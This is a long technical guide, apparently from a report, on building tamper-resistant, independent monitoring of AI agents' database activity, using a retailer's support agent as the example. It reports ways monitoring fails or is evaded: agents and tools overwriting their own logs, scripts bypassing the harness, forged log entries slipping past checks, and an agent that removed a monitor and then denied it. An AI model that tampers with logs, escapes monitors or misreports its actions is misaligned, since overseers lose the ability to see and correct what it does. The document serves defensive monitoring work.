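The harness logs only what passes through its own code. If a script in the sandbox finds the database password and opens its own connection, the harness log may record that the script ran but not which queries it sent. Similarly, a gateway can log only the traffic that passes through it. Levine and colleagues found AI applications at Datadog that contacted model providers directly, so an inventory based on gateway traffic would have missed them. Pirch and colleagues note that agents increasingly use tools without MCP, and an MCP gateway can't log those calls.

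An action can also happen before logging begins. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill (a package of instructions that an agent can load) for Claude Code. While Claude Code was preparing the text for the model, commands in the skill read a GitHub access token and sent it to an attacker's address. The model then refused to run the skill. A log of the model's inputs and outputs would have included the refusal but not the theft of the token.

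In October 2026, outside evaluators reported that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered all of the company's internal agent activity and that agents could in principle have evaded it (CNA, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*; The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

Sysdig says the kernel registers about seven processes for every action that an agent writes in its log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Sysdig published this figure to promote its product and didn't explain how it measured it. One command to test a program can start a shell, a compiler and several helper programs, so even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that agents conceal six actions out of seven.

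The ratio also provides little information about databases. The support agent doesn't need to start a new process to send a query over an open connection, so a count of processes would miss all 60,000 daily queries.

Kernel sensors can also miss activity. Pirch and colleagues used eBPF to observe agents in their tests and found that a sensor attached to one process can miss its child processes. Containers made tracking harder because Docker's background program starts them. The researchers had to extend their sensor to follow both child processes and containers.

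The same tests show how easily someone can alter an agent's log. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four general-purpose agents, in most cases with the recommended settings. An attacker who could only send messages to the agent tampered with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but failed on Nanobot. Most such agents write their logs to a plain file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

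The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, and these agents run on their users' own machines with broad access. A company's support agent with a few fixed tools would probably be harder to exploit. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University says current monitoring is likely to miss behaviours such as agents editing their own activity logs.

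People can also alter logs without malicious intent. For example, a developer who shortens log entries to save space might remove the customer number, and nobody would notice until an investigator needed it.

The fault that makes a query harmful can also crash the application before it logs the query. Suppose the harness logs each tool call only after the tool returns its result. A query without a filter returns the orders of all 2 million customers, and the harness runs out of memory and crashes before writing the entry. The database's own log would still contain the query, because the database had finished running it before the crash.

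A compromised component can have the same effect. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that can pass requests between applications and model providers. If the retailer had used one of them both to send model requests and to log them, it could not have trusted the requests or the logs.

Finally, a complete and unaltered harness log can still fail to show what ran on the database. Suppose the harness logs the model's request to call `get_orders` for customer 48213, then the model's statement that it has checked the parcel. If a bug in the MCP server put 48214 in the query instead, both entries accurately record what the model wrote, but neither records the query that ran.

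The agent's account can also be false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent removed a monitor and denied it when the user asked. Sysdig's chief technology officer, Loris Degioanni, argues that such accounts are useful context but not evidence, and that a mismatch between an agent's report and its actions should raise an alert. Checking for mismatches is a good use for the harness log, but it requires a second record to compare the log with.

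### How much a second monitor adds

A second monitor helps only when it records what the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss a fraction p of harmful queries, and β is the share of those misses that have a common cause, such as a full disk that both use. Reliability engineers use this kind of model for backup equipment:

```
P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²
```

The term βp is the chance that a common cause makes both monitors miss a query. Each monitor also independently misses a fraction (1 − β)p of queries, so the chance that both miss the same query by coincidence is ((1 − β)p)².

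The table uses p = 0.1 and a rate of one harmful query in 100,000, or about 219 a year. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| β | Calculation | Both miss | Harmful queries a year that neither records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0.1² | 1% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 + 0.09² | 1.81% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.05² | 5.25% | 11 |
| 1 | 0.1 + 0 | 10% | 22 |

At β = 1, the second monitor adds nothing. At β = 0.5, halving both monitors' miss rates to 5% would lower the retailer's joint rate from 5.25% to about 2.6%. Keeping the miss rates at 10% and reducing β to 0.1 instead would lower the joint rate to 1.81%. Removing common causes can therefore help more than improving each monitor.

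Some common causes of failure are easy to overlook. Two DAM products from different vendors share one if both read pgAudit's log. The harness log and an MCP gateway both miss a script that connects to the database directly, so that pair has a high β for such queries. The harness log and the native audit log have much less in common, but they still share a cause of failure if one administrator can switch off both.

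The formula assumes that misses happen by chance. An attacker who finds a route that neither monitor covers can send every query through it, and both monitors will miss them all. An agent that keeps looking for another way to finish its task may find the same route.

US agencies advise organizations to design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to use independent external auditors. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes these practices, which NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in October 2026. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but a company that only deploys agents can apply them too.

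### Objections to an outside monitor

A monitor outside the application has no record of why the agent acted. A database log can show that a task for Dana read customer 48213's orders, but the reason, a refund, is in the conversation. Software that monitors employees' computers has the same problem. Sophos, which sells such software, examined a week of data on AI agents that had set off its detection rules on Windows machines, and found that some of the agents' activity looked the same as an attacker's.

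Such software also can't tell a coding agent from its user, so Elastic, another monitoring company, used hooks in Cursor to build a log at the agent layer.

Varonis concludes that controls as well as logs belong in the agent layer. It describes database monitoring of people as largely a deterrent, since administrators behave better when they know someone is watching. An agent can't lose its job, so a warning doesn't deter it. A control in the agent layer can also compare an action with the task before the action happens. For example, the harness could stop the support agent from reading orders when the customer has asked only about opening hours.

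This is a good argument for adding controls to the agent layer, although monitoring can still deter the people who decide what an agent may do. Varonis also explains why those controls aren't enough. In its example, a developer asks an agent to change the structure of some tables. The request looks harmless, but the agent may delete an index to save time, or create new logins whose permissions outlast the task. Only the database records these effects. Varonis sells software for both layers, so it benefits from concluding that companies need both, but the example still holds.

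The purpose supplied by a harness may also be false, since a compromised harness could label every query "refund". The issuer of per-task logins is a more reliable source of information about the customer and the agent. But the retailer must still define what each kind of task may read, because a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", as Arora says in The Indian Express.

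Cost is a second objection, and it can be serious. In 2021, the US government ordered agencies to keep far more logs, after several had lacked the logs they needed to investigate major attacks. According to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026), the government replaced the order in May 2026, concluding in a memo that keeping vast amounts of log data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

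CISA's guide to the new rules recommends keeping only the data that analysts search regularly in expensive storage. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) gives the federal baseline as six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable ones. The support agent's 22 GB a year would cost very little to keep. Staff time to run another system and read its alerts is the larger expense, which the retailer can limit by monitoring only the agents' logins and the databases with customer data.

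The monitor can also become a target. CISA treats logging systems as critical to security because an attacker who compromises one can prevent attacks from being detected and corrupt evidence. It also warns that central storage can become a fragile bottleneck. The more the monitor can do, the greater the risk. A proxy may hold database passwords and can stop every query, and a flaw in a host sensor could give an attacker administrator rights on the database server. Collecting an existing log adds less risk if the collector can read the log but not change the database. For some databases, a less independent monitor may therefore be safer.

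Privacy is the hardest objection to answer fully. With parameter values switched on, a year of the support agent's log would contain about 22 million entries, many of them showing when a particular customer needed help. Secrets can also end up in logs by accident. In 1980, James P. Anderson Co. warned that a record of failed logins could contain the passwords of honest users who had mistyped them, and that this might be a greater danger than the attacks the record was meant to reveal. If a customer typed a card number into the chat and the agent searched for it with `run_query`, the log would contain that number too.

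The retailer can reduce the exposure by recording how many rows a query returned instead of their contents. It can also replace each customer number with a code computed using a secret key. The same customer always gets the same code, so the monitor can still detect a task that reads two customers' orders. Only investigators with the key can identify the customers. This works well with `get_orders`, where the customer number is a separate parameter, but with `run_query`, personal data can appear anywhere in the SQL, and automatic removal will miss some of it.

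### Where each monitor is needed

Every agent needs a harness log, because no other record contains the conversation and the model's choice of tool. That log may be enough for an agent that reads only public product descriptions, because a missing entry would do little harm as long as the agent's login and network access restrict it to those descriptions.

Once an agent can read customer data or change anything, the retailer also needs a record of its activity from the database. The native audit log is usually the cheapest source. It is independent enough for the support agent with `get_orders` if the agent's login has no superuser rights and another system collects the entries promptly. On a managed database, a cloud activity stream such as Aurora's can provide the same record.

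A database proxy can block statements as well as record them, so it becomes worthwhile when the agent writes its own SQL or when no query may run without a record. The retailer should also keep the database's native log to cover direct connections that bypass the proxy.

An MCP gateway is useful when several agents share many tools, because it can apply one set of rules to all of them. It also covers tools that don't use the database, such as one that pays refunds through an outside service. None of the three database monitors would record that payment. But the gateway shares too many blind spots with the harness log to replace a record from the database.

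A host sensor is most valuable when the people a company has to monitor include its database administrators. A separate security team should manage the sensor, because it adds little protection against administrators who control it.

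## Building a monitor that the application cannot alter or silence

Suppose the retailer runs PostgreSQL on its own servers and its security team installs a host sensor there. At 10:02:11, the sensor captures the support agent's query for customer 48213's orders. The record of that query has to reach a place where neither the agent's developers nor the database administrators can change or delete it.

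### From the sensor to a separate account

1. The sensor gives the record a sequence number and sends it over an encrypted connection to a collector. The collector runs in a separate cloud account, the log account, which only the security team administers.
2. The sensor identifies itself with its own certificate, which lets it add records but not read, change or delete them.
3. The collector adds the time of receipt, masks personal data and links the record to the previous one with a hash.
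4. The collector writes the record to storage that refuses deletions for a year.

A database administrator could still stop the sensor or use its certificate to send false records, but could not remove records that had already arrived. The administrator could remove records still waiting on the database server, so the sensor should send them promptly. By default, SQL Server's built-in audit holds records for at most one second. At 42 queries a minute, that delay usually exposes at most one record.

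In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar separation with coding agents. A process outside the harness's control recorded the traffic between harness and model in a ledger. In the strictest test, the ledger's two writers used separate database roles, and a logging proxy was each run's only network exit. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The researchers also examined 16 existing agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

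On a managed database, the provider can deliver the activity records. AWS notes that a company can put someone other than the database administrator in charge of an activity stream and can send the records to another account or region.

### Rules, readers and masking

| Role | Monitoring rules | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developers | May request changes | No access |
| Database administrators | May request changes | No access |
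| Security analysts | May propose changes | Masked records |
| Investigators | No access | Full text, if a second person approves |
| Log account administrators | Apply changes that a colleague has approved | No access to the full text |

The monitor's rules need as much protection as its records, because someone can hide a login's activity by adding a rule to ignore it. In SQL Server, for example, an administrator can add a filter to an audit, and a login with the permissions Microsoft lists can alter or drop the audit. According to AWS, Amazon's managed Oracle service ignores the audit settings in the database's usual configuration while an activity stream is running, so changing those settings does not silence the stream. The retailer's collector should record every rule change alongside the queries, with the old rule, the new one and the names of both people.

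The retailer also has to mask sensitive data. AWS warns that an Aurora stream contains the full SQL text, including any sensitive data, and that Aurora removes only the database passwords it recognises. The retailer's collector could store each statement as the fingerprint, the keyed code for the customer number, and an encrypted copy of the original text. Analysts would see only the fingerprint and the code.

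A hash without a secret key would not hide the customer, because anyone could hash all 2 million customer numbers and look up the match. Vault's audit log also uses keyed codes, but HashiCorp's *Audit devices* notes that it masks only text strings, so a customer number sent as an integer would appear unmasked. Vault also creates a new key when an administrator disables and re-enables an audit device, and nobody can then compare values with the old codes. The retailer should therefore keep its keys for as long as its records.

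### What a hash chain can prove

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value that changes if the text changes. A hash chain uses this to link each record to the one before:

```
h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)
```

Here r_i is the new record, h_{i−1} is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

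Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which take too long to compute by hand. This example uses a simpler function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the customer number and keeps the last three digits, starting with 0 as the first previous hash.

| Record | Customer | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 48213 | 7 × 0 + 48213 = 48213 | 213 |
| r₂ | 51907 | 7 × 213 + 51907 = 53398 | 398 |
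| r₃ | 50120 | 7 × 398 + 50120 = 52906 | 906 |

Suppose a forger changes the customer in the second record to 48213, to hide that the agent read customer 51907's orders. A program that checks the chain calculates 7 × 213 + 48213 = 49704, which gives the hash 704, but the log has 398. If the forger also replaces 398 with 704, the third hash should be 048, but the log still has 906. The forger therefore has to replace every later hash as well. The chain is then consistent again, and only a copy of the old value 906 stored elsewhere reveals the change.

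A secret key in the hash function stops a forger who can write to the log but doesn't have the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed hash chain against five kinds of tampering, including changing a field, deleting a middle entry and swapping entries. The check caught all 500 attempts, but the tests did not include removing entries from the end of the log.

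A forger can easily delete records from the end of the log. If the third record is deleted, the remaining hashes are 213 and 398, and both are correct. As *BioFirewall* (2026) notes, every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The retailer therefore has to store the latest hash and the record count outside the log. Because the log keeps growing, the checker needs the count to know which record should have the hash 906.

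Someone who doesn't control the log, such as the retailer's outside auditor or a public time-stamping service, should hold the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs both a log and its protection, others still have to trust the operator, whatever the log records. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) adds that the interval between copies determines how much recent history someone could remove unnoticed. For the support agent, that would be up to about 2,500 records with hourly copies, or about 42 with copies every minute.

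AWS uses a chain like this in CloudTrail, its log of calls to Amazon's cloud services. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how CloudTrail writes an hourly digest file containing a hash of each log file from that hour and the signature of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest with its own private key. The digests can also prove that CloudTrail delivered no log files in a given hour, so an investigator can tell whether missing logs were deleted or never delivered. Turning the feature on only creates the digests, so someone still has to check the log files against them.

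A hash chain can't reveal a query that was never recorded. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent Aider's own log, then made Aider omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain was valid in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a chained log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

### Write-once storage

A chain reveals a deletion after it has happened, whereas write-once storage prevents it by refusing to change or remove a file until a set date. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud settings, recommends Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, for CloudTrail's digest files. Object Lock has a mode in which administrators with a special permission can lift the lock early, and a stricter mode in which nobody can, including the account's owner. The retailer needs the stricter mode to protect these files from its own log administrators.

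Strict write-once storage also preserves mistakes. If a customer's card number reaches it in readable form, the retailer can't remove the number for a year, so the collector has to mask or encrypt personal data before storing it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, clears the encrypted contents of old records but keeps the records. Its hash chain stays valid because the hashes don't cover those contents. Where storage forbids that change, the retailer could encrypt each month's text with a different key and destroy the key when the text is no longer needed.

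### Reconciling the two logs

The database record is most useful when the retailer compares it with the application's log. Reading one log carefully is a poor substitute. When Dai and colleagues showed AI models only the harness's logs, one model identified 49% of the altered copies. Another identified 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered copies.

Reconciliation has three steps:

1. Normalise the entries. Convert both logs to the same time zone and the same fingerprints, and remove commands such as `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` that the application doesn't log. Combine records that describe one statement. Aurora MySQL, for example, writes two records with the same statement ID, which AWS says can arrive in either order.
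2. Match the entries by task, fingerprint and time, using each entry only once.
3. Examine the entries that remain on each side.

The matching works as follows:

```
for each application entry, oldest first:
    find unmatched database entries with the same
      task and fingerprint, within 5 seconds
    if there are any, match the earliest
    otherwise, mark the entry "application only"
```

mark the remaining database entries "database only"
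```

With per-task logins, the task number on the database side comes from the login, so the application can't choose it. The comparison should include database entries from a few seconds before and after the hour, or a query sent at 10:59:59 may go unmatched. Because a fingerprint omits the customer number, the program should also compare the customer codes within each matched pair. Otherwise, it would accept a log entry for customer 48213 as the match for a query about customer 48214.

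Matching each entry only once prevents a single genuine entry from accounting for a hundred copies of the same query. Dai and colleagues discovered the need for this rule when they asked a model to add false entries that their check would miss. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence succeeded. A stricter version of the check allowed each ledger entry only one match. After they repaired it, this version caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one agent.

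Suppose that in one hour the application logs 2,500 statements and the database side logs 2,512. The program matches 2,495 of them, leaving 5 that appear only in the application's log and 17 that appear only in the database's record.

| Found only in | Statements | What the investigation finds |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | 2 | The connection failed before the database received them |
| Application log | 2 | The logged text has a customer filter that the database never received |
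| Application log | 1 | No explanation |
| Database record | 12 | The monitor's own test queries, one every five minutes |
| Database record | 2 | The same two statements, without the customer filter |
| Database record | 3 | A script in the sandbox connected with the password for `shop_app` |

The five missing entries and five unexpected ones cancel out in the totals, leaving a difference of 12 that matches the 12 test queries. Someone who compared only the totals would therefore conclude that the logs agreed. The three direct connections are the most urgent, because the sandbox should have no route to the database. The two statements without a filter point to a faulty or compromised MCP server, and their row counts show how much they returned.

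The unexplained entry may mean that the monitor lost a record or that the application logged a query it never sent. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends calling such a case undecidable and naming the record that would settle it, because an event missing from a record may still have happened. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log shows three emails and the mail gateway's log shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

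The retailer should expect false alarms at first. In a trial by Dai and colleagues, the check wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because of a single harmless pattern. Additional exemptions reduced the number to 1, but the researchers wrote some of them after seeing the logs. They then repeated the test with another company's model, using rules set in advance. The check found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. The tests used short coding tasks, so the retailer would have to measure its own error rates.

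### Noticing that the monitor has gone silent

In September 2024, Microsoft lost more than two weeks of some customers' security logs, affecting products including Entra and Sentinel, according to Cybersecurity Dive. There was no attack, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that a fix to the log collection service triggered a bug in the programs that upload the logs.

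A heartbeat is a message that the sensor sends at regular intervals, even when there are no queries. If the retailer's sensor sends one every minute and the alarm sounds after three are missing, the agent can make about 126 queries before the alarm sounds. A single large query could copy 1.8 million records in that time, at the earlier rate of 10,000 a second. A ten-second interval would reduce that to 300,000. The alarm should run outside the collector so that a broken collector can't silence it.

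Aurora's activity streams contain heartbeats, but a sample program on AWS's database blog discards them before storing the records. A retailer that copied the program would lose this signal unless another program checked the heartbeats first.

Sequence numbers reveal records lost between the sensor and storage. If record 8,043 follows record 8,040, two are missing. A statement that the sensor failed to capture leaves no gap, because it never received a number.

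Harmless test queries can also check that the database's activity is being recorded. Every five minutes, a program that the security team controls queries the database for the orders of a customer who doesn't exist, with a new random number in a comment. If no record with that number reaches the log account within a minute, the program raises an alarm. The query should use a login with the same recording settings as the agent's. Each sensor needs its own test, because a fault may affect only some of them. The Microsoft bug affected only some of the upload programs, so tests sent through the others would not have detected it.

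The same method works for other logs. dc-tec's *Audit request and response failures*, a guide for the secret manager OpenBao, tells operators to send a permitted request for non-sensitive data after a failure and confirm that its entries arrive. An administrator could still hide queries by keeping the test entries and filtering out everything else. Reconciliation would catch that, because the application's entries would have no match.

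### Whether to continue without a record

A host sensor only observes, so queries continue when it breaks. For the system to fail closed, another component has to cut off the agent's access. The service that issues per-task logins could refuse new ones when the sensor's last heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old, while a script ends the agent's open sessions. Some queries would still run unrecorded before access was cut off.

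A database proxy can close that gap by holding each statement until the log account confirms that it has stored the record. But this delays every query, and a fault in the log account stops the agent.

Some database engines offer the choice themselves. Microsoft describes three settings for SQL Server:

| Setting | If the server can't write the audit record |
|---|---|
| `CONTINUE` (the default) | Queries run without a record |
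| `FAIL_OPERATION` | Queries that require a record fail, and others run |
| `SHUTDOWN` | The whole server stops |

A US defence guide reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024) calls for a shutdown unless the application's owner decides that availability matters more than a complete record. Under the later edition (STIG Viewer, 2025), an auditor reports any other setting as a violation unless the system's documentation gives availability priority. A shutdown would close the retailer's checkout because of a fault in the agent's record. `FAIL_OPERATION`, with an audit limited to the agents' logins, would stop only the agents. pgAudit has no such setting, so on PostgreSQL the retailer needs the issuer or a proxy.

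Failing closed also lets anyone who can disable the audit log stop the application. Vault doesn't answer requests that none of its audit devices can record, so HashiCorp recommends at least two devices. The second device helps if the first fails outright, but if either one accepts data and never finishes writing it, every request waits, even though the other device works.

The retailer should also test the setting. In the forum thread *Vault file audit log availability behaviour*, a user removed all permissions from Vault's only log file and then deleted it, but Vault kept answering requests. On Linux, a program can keep writing to a file it has open after the file is deleted, so Vault probably treated each entry as recorded. HashiCorp's *Blocked Audit Logging* confirms that Vault handles log files differently from its other audit devices.

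The choice between failing open and failing closed depends on the harm at stake. The agent should stop if:

```
harmful queries per hour × extra harm from each
  when there is no record
    > cost of stopping the agent for an hour
```

Suppose an hour without the support agent costs the retailer $500 in staff time. The agent sends 2,500 queries an hour, so if one in 100,000 is harmful, it sends an average of 0.025 harmful queries an hour. Stopping the agent while the monitor is down is worthwhile if the lack of a record adds more than $500 / 0.025 = $20,000 to the harm from each harmful query. But an attacker may disable the monitor, so harmful queries are probably more common during an outage. If they were ten times as common, the threshold would fall to $2,000.

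An agent that reads only public product descriptions can therefore continue while staff repair the monitor. The support agent should stop, because one unrecorded query could expose many customers, and the retailer might not know whom to notify. An agent that can change or delete data should also stop, because the retailer may not know what to restore without a record.

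## Placing isolation and monitoring in an enterprise control set

If the support agent's monitor fails on a Saturday night, someone has to notice, stop the agent and later decide whether it can restart. The retailer therefore needs a named owner for each control and evidence that the control works.

### Owners, evidence and tests

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) organises incident response around the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The table groups the retailer's controls similarly.

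| Function | Control | Owner | Evidence for an auditor | Test that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Sandbox and outbound rules | Platform team | Configuration and its change history | A script tries to open the password file and reach an unlisted site |
| Prevent | Database permissions | Database administrators | Every grant, with the name of whoever approved it | A login for customer 48213 requests customer 48214's orders |
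| Detect | Database record | Security team | Sample records and the hash held by an outsider | A test query must reach the log account within a minute |
| Detect | Alerts and reconciliation | Security team | Each alert or unmatched entry, with its explanation | A colleague breaks a rule without warning the analysts |
| Respond | Stopping an agent | Security team | Each stop order and how long it took | A test agent reads decoy records until someone stops it |
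| Recover | Backups | Database administrators | Dates and results of past restorations | Staff restore yesterday's orders to a spare server |

The agents' developers own none of these controls. They maintain the harness, its prompts and its tools, and their managers probably judge them by how many chats the agent completes. If they also ran the monitor, they would have a reason to loosen any rule that interrupted the agent. Either team should be able to stop an agent without asking the other, but restarting it should require both teams.

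Companies often give auditors a screenshot of a setting, which doesn't prove that the setting works. A test needs both a result that would count as failure and a comparison. If the request for customer 48214's orders returns no rows, the row-level policy may have worked, or the database may have been empty. The same test should also request customer 48213's orders and receive three rows.

Alarms need to be tested with deliberate faults, because one that has been silent for a year may be broken. For example, the security team could switch off recording for a test login and check that someone responds.

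Containment also needs planning. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a NIST workshop in May, where participants warned that isolating one host may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can use several tools and services. The workshop report calls for more work on revoking credentials and on containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns of the opposite danger, that a company that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend its entire system unnecessarily.

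Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at AWS, advises companies to prepare a decision tree that covers what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. At the retailer, disabling one task's login ends one chat. Disabling all the support agent's logins sends every chat to staff, and disconnecting the database also closes the checkout. The security team should be free to take the first two steps immediately, but a named manager should decide on the third.

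### The October 2026 guide to incidents involving AI agents

The US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* on 16 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order tells US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, so the guide also covers agents with no more than human abilities.

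Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A lawyer writing in The National Law Review predicts that courts and others will use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. Even as a prediction, this gives the retailer a reason to record why it departs from any of them.

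The guide defines a control incident as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. An action counts as instructed if the operator or an attacker told the agent to take it. At the retailer, an agent that read the neighbours' orders to solve a delivery problem could cause a control incident. A mistaken query that broke the retailer's rules might also count, but a query caused by a customer's prompt injection would not.

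This distinction helps little in the first hour, because the database logs the same statement in each case. The retailer should contain the agent the same way whatever the cause and classify the incident afterwards.

For evidence, the guide recommends keeping model weights, training checkpoints, the agent's environment, sandbox and network logs, and the tool calls that controls blocked. Logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

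The retailer rents its model, so it can't preserve the weights, but it can record the model's version and keep the conversation, the tool descriptions and the sandbox's software image. The original outputs are essential evidence because the retailer can't count on reproducing the incident later. As the NIST workshop noted, a model may respond differently under similar conditions.

To contain an incident, the guide recommends automatically shutting down the affected agent, revoking any credentials it accessed and pausing similar agents. Investigators should rebuild compromised environments and look for anything the agent left behind, such as a backdoor in code or a hidden way to communicate. Shutdown policies should also cover a monitor that fails or is tampered with, which backs the decision to stop the support agent when its record is unavailable.

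Before a restart, the operator should check that monitors, logs, network rules and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also replay the incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it. The retailer, for example, could rerun the harmful query on decoy data.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, criticises the guide from the perspective of companies that agents affect. The guide recommends monitoring the model, harness, host and network, but it doesn't list identity, meaning the logins, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts. The objection is fair for the retailer, whose clearest evidence about the 10:05 query came from a per-task login.

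The article also warns that logs kept for the typical 90 days may be gone before anyone reports an incident. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. The retailer's one-year retention would cover both delays. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile such retention with privacy duties in advance, and the retailer's masking and encryption keys would help.

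*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) released with ASD and other partners, is the more natural starting point for the retailer, but the October guide is more specific about evidence and restarts.

### What standards and laws require

None of the main security standards requires a company to record an agent's queries independently of the application. Several require protected logs, and some also require companies to separate the duties of the people involved.

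The closest is NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. These seven controls cover most of the retailer's design:

| Control | Subject | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | Separation of duties | Different teams run the agents and the monitor |
| AC-6 | Least privilege | Narrow grants and per-task logins |
| AU-9 | Protection of audit information | Separate log account and write-once storage |
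| AU-12 | Generation of audit records | Native audit log or host sensor |
| SC-7 | Boundary protection | Default-deny outbound rules |
| SC-39 | Process isolation | Part of the sandbox |
| SI-4 | System monitoring | Detection rules and alerts |

Together, AC-5 and AU-9 can make a monitor's administration and storage independent. One optional enhancement of AU-9 puts the records on a physically separate system, and another limits who may manage them. But a company could satisfy AC-5 and AU-9 with a well-protected copy of the harness log, which would still omit any query the harness didn't report.

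SC-39 (Process Isolation) also doesn't require a sandbox, so an auditor who asks only about that control won't learn whether the agent has one. An ordinary operating system can meet SC-39 by giving each process its own memory, even if a process can still read the database password from disk.

Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026) list AU-9 and AU-12 under evidence collection in a draft model of incident response, so the retailer can use the same records for audits and investigations. NIST has also proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay selects and adapts SP 800-53 controls for a particular use.

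| Text | Who has to follow it | What it requires of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | Protected logs and separate duties; separate storage in some cases |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle payment cards | Protected logs with a central copy |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Companies that want certification | Protected logs, monitoring and separate duties, unless the company justifies an exclusion |
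| OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications | Nobody | No requirements; describes risks and countermeasures |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Automatic logging and retention |
| October 2026 guide | Nobody | Recommends monitors and logs that agents can't interfere with |

PCI DSS applies if the retailer stores card data. Requirement 7 limits access to what a job needs and allows only responsible administrators to query stored card data directly, so an agent with `run_query` should not have access to a database that holds that data. Requirement 8 covers identifying users and managing application accounts. Requirement 10 covers logs, including keeping them for a year and detecting logging failures.

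The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group, lists risks such as tool misuse and abuse of identity. Podala Narasimha aligns ten threats with OWASP's work, including actions that nobody can trace to a requester, a prompt and an approval. The list is useful for finding missing controls, but it doesn't establish whether a control works.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. A company that uses such a system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An agent that answers questions about parcels probably isn't high-risk, but one that assesses customers' creditworthiness generally is. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

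In the US, NIST also plans to adapt its incident-response guide to AI and may update its log management guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For now, the retailer should decide for itself how independent its monitor should be, based on the harm its agents could cause.

### Scoring a sandbox

None of these texts helps a buyer compare two sandbox products. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, attempts this. It is the scheme that Coder's chief executive tried to apply to OpenAI's sandbox. Its seven layers are computing isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of the agent's actions, and observability. For the file with the database password, the strength scores might mean:

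| Strength | Meaning | Protection of the password file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Any script can read it |
| 1 | Cooperative | A setting tells programs to avoid it, but they can ignore the setting |
| 2 | Enforced by software that an operator can reconfigure | A service outside the sandbox checks each file request |
| 3 | Enforced by the kernel and irreversible | Landlock blocks the file |
| 4 | Structural | The file doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

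A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how finely someone can adjust the control. The taxonomy's first version covers 26 products. Its condition for preventing data theft is a strength of at least 2 in all three layers: files, network and credentials. Claude Code has a strength of 3 for files and network but 1 for credentials, so it doesn't meet the condition alone. Adding nono, a local sandbox with a score of 3 for credentials, would satisfy it.

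The taxonomy scores a combination by taking the higher strength at each layer, which assumes that the stronger control covers everything in the weaker product's layer. A credential broker might, for instance, protect the courier's API key but leave the database password in a file. The retailer should test the combination instead of relying on the calculated score.

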